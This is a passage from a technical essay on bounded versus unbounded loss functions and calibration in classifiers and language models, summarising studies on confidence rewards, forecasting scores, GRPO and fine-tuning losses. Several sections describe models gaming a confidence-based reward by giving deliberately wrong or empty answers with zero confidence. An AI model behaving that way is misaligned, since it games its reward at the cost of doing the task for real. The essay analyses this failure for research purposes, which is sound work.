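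García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, calculate such limits for whole datasets. They extend earlier results, which covered only the loss 1 − p (half of MAE), to cross-entropy, the quadratic loss and a family of losses based on powers of p. For a finite dataset, finding the limit is a convex optimisation problem. Considering only small groups of classes at a time reduces the computation and still gives a valid limit, though it may be lower than the true one.

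Their results also weaken the argument that cross-entropy makes infinitely steep logits inevitable. They show that the best possible classifier under cross-entropy, when an attacker is present, is a softmax of functions that depend on the penalty for altering an input. If that penalty is the distance moved divided by a constant τ, each logit changes by at most 1/τ per unit of distance. The steepness therefore comes from minimising cross-entropy on clean examples alone, and adding an attacker of this kind removes it even though the loss is still unbounded.

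## Does the bound matter when language models are trained to give probabilities?

Most of the networks discussed so far classify photographs. A language model is also a classifier, but its classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers minimise cross-entropy over enormous amounts of text, and the correct class is the token that actually came next.

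Language models trained with an unbounded loss are often well calibrated, so an unbounded loss isn't enough to cause overconfidence. A bound matters more when developers later reward a model both for right answers and for reporting its confidence accurately, because with an unbounded score, a deliberately wrong answer can earn the highest reward. In forecasts of news events, where the model doesn't choose an answer, the unbounded log score did about as well as the bounded scores.

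### Calibration after pretraining

A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris" or "It's Paris", so the probability of a single token doesn't measure its confidence in the answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping the ones with the same meaning. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. They treated the most common answer as the model's prediction when measuring calibration.

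They ran more than 650 of these tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using four sets of questions on mathematics and general knowledge. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Less accurate models were no worse calibrated than more accurate ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this using Błasiok and colleagues' result that a predictor is calibrated if no simple correction to its outputs would lower its expected loss. They prove that the same holds for confidence measured by sampling. For example, if a model has a confidence of 0.7 on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, the correction is to make every phrasing of the answer it gives most often less likely. They argue, but only partly prove, that pretraining removes any miscalibration that is easy for the model to correct. To correct the overconfidence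 in this example, the model must predict how its own answers will be distributed before it writes the first token.

A more general version of their theorem covers every proper loss. On this account, calibration comes from using a proper loss and from training that lowers it on new text, whether or not the loss has a maximum.

The explanation also implies that calibration should fail when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the model usually can't predict its final answer in advance. Pretrained models that reasoned through mathematics problems were indeed poorly calibrated, but they were underconfident. The most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, even when many of the others were different.

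Later training can also damage calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy on example conversations were fairly well calibrated. The third was trained further with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its calibration was significantly worse.

The overconfident image classifiers of Guo and colleagues were also trained with cross-entropy, so the loss alone can't explain why they differ in calibration from pretrained language models. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Developers of language models monitor the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training while the test loss rises, as it did in the CIFAR runs described earlier.

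These results concern confidence measured by sampling. The next experiments show that when a pretrained model is instead prompted to give its confidence as a number, that number can be very inaccurate.

### Rewarding right answers

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers correctly with probability p, its expected reward is p. Maximising the expected reward is therefore the same as minimising 1 − p, which is half of MAE.

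This objective is bounded and improper. As with MAE, a model scores best by always giving the most likely answer, however doubtful that answer is. Any confidence the model states has no effect on its score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained this way almost always stated a confidence between 90% and 100%.

Their remedy is to have the model state a confidence q after each answer and to subtract from the reward a penalty of (1 − q)² if the answer is right or q² if it is wrong. This is the Brier loss counting only one of the two squared gaps, so its maximum is 1.

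The obvious danger is that a model can avoid the penalty altogether by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Whether this is profitable depends on the score. In the following calculation, p is the chance that the chosen answer is right. The Brier and log scores are both proper, so the best confidence to state is q = p. With the Brier score, the expected reward is then

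p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p − p(1 − p) = p².

With the log score, it is

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

| Chance that the answer is right | Reward with Brier score | Reward with log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the Brier score, an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more. This isn't true of the log score, where an honest attempt earns more than a surely wrong answer only if its chance of being right is above about 65%, so an answer with a 60% chance earns less.

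Giving λ points for a right answer instead of 1 doesn't fully remove the problem. The slope of the expected reward under the log score is then

λ + log(p/(1 − p)),

which falls to minus infinity as p approaches zero, however large λ is. Some unlikely answers will therefore always earn less than a surely wrong one. But the range of affected answers shrinks quickly. The chance of success below which a wrong answer pays better is 65% for λ = 1, 31% for λ = 2, 1.8% for λ = 5 and about 0.01% for λ = 10. A large λ could make the fault harmless in practice, although the confidence would then account for a smaller part of the reward.

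### The condition for an honest answer

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. Let S(q, 1) be the penalty for stating confidence q when the answer is right, and S(q, 0) the penalty when it is wrong. For a smooth proper score, the slope of the expected reward at q = p is

λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0).

The change in q adds nothing to this slope, because q = p already minimizes the expected penalty. A more likely answer therefore never has a lower expected reward than a less likely one if and only if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is at most λ for every p. For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the log score, it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without bound as p approaches 0, so no finite λ is enough. Every bounded proper score meets the condition for some finite λ.

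Capping the penalty isn't enough if λ is too small, because the penalty must also be small enough compared with the reward for being right. With the Brier score and λ = 0.5, the expected reward is p² − 0.5p, which is negative whenever the chance of success p is between 0 and 50%. Limiting stated confidences to between 0.001 and 0.999 caps the log penalty at about 6.9. With λ = 1, however, an answer with a 60% chance of being right still earns −0.07 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong earns −0.001. The condition holds for this capped log score only once λ reaches about 6.9.

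### Stated confidence in practice

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. They kept both paragraphs for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets. As an alternative, they trained a second model to judge how likely each answer was to be right. All figures are percentages, and ECE is calculated from ten bins.

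| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
| Same, with a judge trained on cross-entropy | 63.0 | 7 | 53.9 | 24 |
| Same, with a judge trained on the Brier loss | 63.0 | 9 | 53.9 | 33 |
| Right answers and Brier score | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |
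| Right answers and log score | 59.5 | 7 | 53.6 | 21 |
| Brier score only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the Brier score to the reward reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 37% to 3% and left accuracy almost unchanged. Most of the reduction came from the reward, not from extra reasoning. The model trained only for right answers still had an ECE of 34% when it had to discuss its uncertainty before stating a confidence. On the other question sets, calibration error remained large with every method.

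A bounded score can fail completely, as the last row shows. The model got no reward for right answers, so it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero. Its calibration was perfect because none of those answers were right.

The log score, by contrast, didn't cause a collapse on HotpotQA. The model trained with it was 2.6 points less accurate than the one trained with the Brier score, a difference that could be chance with 1,000 test questions. The collapse did occur in an artificial task that Damani and colleagues designed to provoke it. The model was given up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong. The model trained with the log score answered −1 with zero confidence almost every time, while the one trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time and had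 an ECE of 2%.

Damani and colleagues think the collapse depends on the data and the size of the model. In the artificial task, the chance of a right answer was usually well below 65%, and the prompt specified the answer that was sure to be wrong. Both conditions would make the trick easier to learn than on HotpotQA.

Comparing the two judges is a cleaner test of a bounded loss against an unbounded one, because a judge can't influence the answer it assesses. The bounded loss had no consistent advantage. On HotpotQA, the judge trained with cross-entropy had a slightly lower ECE. In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, both judges had an ECE of 10%. On unfamiliar questions, the cross-entropy judge did better after training on HotpotQA (24% against 33%) and worse after training on mathematics (33% against 27%).

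Adding the Brier score also helped two other models. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 38% to 9% with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 36% to 23% with Qwen3-8B.

### Forecasts of news events

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five strictly proper scores, using each as the only reward for accuracy. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. The model read summaries of articles published before a cutoff date and gave the probability that the event would happen.

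They limited every forecast to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the log penalty couldn't exceed 6.9. The experiment therefore compares one score with a high maximum to four with low maximums, and doesn't test an unbounded score. Two of the five scores belong to the beta family, whose members differ in which probabilities they weight most. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 0.5. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome.

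| Reward | Largest penalty | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log, with limits | 6.9 | 4.3% | 0.1653 | 74.1% |
| Brier | 1 | 5.7% | 0.1648 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | 1 | 5.4% | 0.1680 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.8 | 4.5% | 0.1677 | 73.7% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5 | 9.5% | 0.1731 | 73.7% |
| No further training | – | 11.0% | 0.1861 | 72.5% |

The model trained with the log score had the lowest ECE, and the one trained with the Brier score had the best Brier score and AUROC. Most of these differences are small, and each row comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues trained three models with each reward, the average AUROC was the same, and the log-score models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662). Their average ECE was still lower (4.3% against 6.6%), although the worst log-score run was no better than the best Brier run.

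Of the five scores, Beta(8,8) has the lowest maximum penalty and gave the worst results. A likely reason is that it gives little weight to errors at low probabilities. If an event has a true probability of 0.05, reporting 0.15 raises the expected penalty by 0.01 under the Brier score but by only about 0.00005 under Beta(8,8). Although Beta(8,8) is strictly proper, it provides almost no training signal in this range, and only 28.5% of the test events happened. The Beta(8,8) model also produced about seven times as many tokens per answer as the spherical one, so the training runs didn't use equal amounts of computation.

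The log score caused no collapse here because the model can't raise its score by giving a wrong answer. It can't replace an uncertain event with one that is sure not to happen. If the true probability is 0.5, the model gets the best expected log score, −0.69, only by reporting 0.5.

A forecasting model that searches for its own evidence can choose what to gather, but this choice is harmless under a strictly proper score. Ye and colleagues, who train such a model, prove that its expected shortfall under any such score is the sum of two gaps, one from evidence the model didn't find and the other from misreporting what the evidence implies. More evidence never lowers the best expected score, whether or not the score is bounded, as long as the expected score is finite. Suppose an article would change the probability of an event from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. Reading it improves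 the expected value of the unbounded log score from −0.69 to −0.33 and that of the bounded Brier score from −0.25 to −0.09.

### A training step that undoes properness

Ye and colleagues also show that the training algorithm can distort a model's probabilities even when the reward is a proper score. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model makes several attempts at the same question, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation.

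Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the forecasts in a group are all close to one value. The standard deviation of their scores is then proportional to the slope of the score at that value, so this division cancels the slope. Under any score, the forecast is pulled up when the event happens exactly as strongly as it is pulled down when the event doesn't happen. Because the event happens more often than not, the forecast drifts towards 1, just as under MAE.

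The distortion affects both the log and Brier scores. With more than two outcomes, it can also flatten the probabilities or shift them from one outcome to another. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome rated most likely was correct. Both Damani and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues left the division out.

### Replacing −log p in fine-tuning

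After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers, again with cross-entropy on each token. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) replaced this loss, −log p, with other functions of p, mainly −p. Adding a constant to a loss doesn't affect training, so −p is equivalent to 1 − p, which is half of MAE. Their wider family, (1 − p^α)/α, is GCE with α in place of q.

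The effect depended on how well the model could already predict the example answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over several tests for mathematics and for medicine. The puzzles are words drawn with keyboard characters.

| Task | Model | Average p before fine-tuning | −log p | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
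| Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-1.5B | about 0.5 | 35.1 | 35.0 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0 |
| Puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.01 | 1.3 | 0 |

This pattern arises because MAE's slope shrinks when p is small. Under −log p, the gradient on a token's logit is about five times as large at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.8. Under −p, it is about one-sixteenth as large. When a model is already good at mathematics, the tokens it finds very unlikely are often accidents of wording or mistakes in the examples, so ignoring them helps. On the puzzles, almost every token is unlikely at first, so the model learns very little under −p. MAE failed on CIFAR-100 for the same reason.

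Li and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping −log p but leaving out every token with p below 0.2. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.2%, more than with −p, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.3%. With a smaller model, training on only the 10% of tokens to which it gave the highest probability produced the best results for every loss function they tried, including −log p. The gain evidently comes from ignoring unlikely tokens and doesn't require a different loss on the others.

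A model can still learn unfamiliar material when its loss has a maximum. Li and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 10, and 0.1 worked best on the puzzles. With α = 0.1, the loss is bounded at 10, but at p = 0.01 its slope is still 63% of cross-entropy's, compared with 1% for −p. On mathematics, accuracy rose until α was about 1 and then stayed roughly level.

The pattern also appeared in other tasks. Fine-tuning with −p worked better for programming, while −log p worked better for languages that are rare in the pretraining data. On general instructions, the better loss changed from −log p to −p as the model grew from 3 to 14 billion parameters.

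These experiments measure how good the answers are, and better answers needn't come with better probabilities. Because −p is improper, it favours false certainty wherever several next tokens are reasonable. On mathematics, −p also left the model with higher average probabilities on its training tokens than −log p did. Repeated answers will therefore probably agree with one another more often than they are right. The argument of Nakkiran and colleagues doesn't rule this out, since it covers only proper losses. Applying their 50-answer test to models fine-tuned with each loss would measure how much calibration is lost in gaining the extra accuracy.
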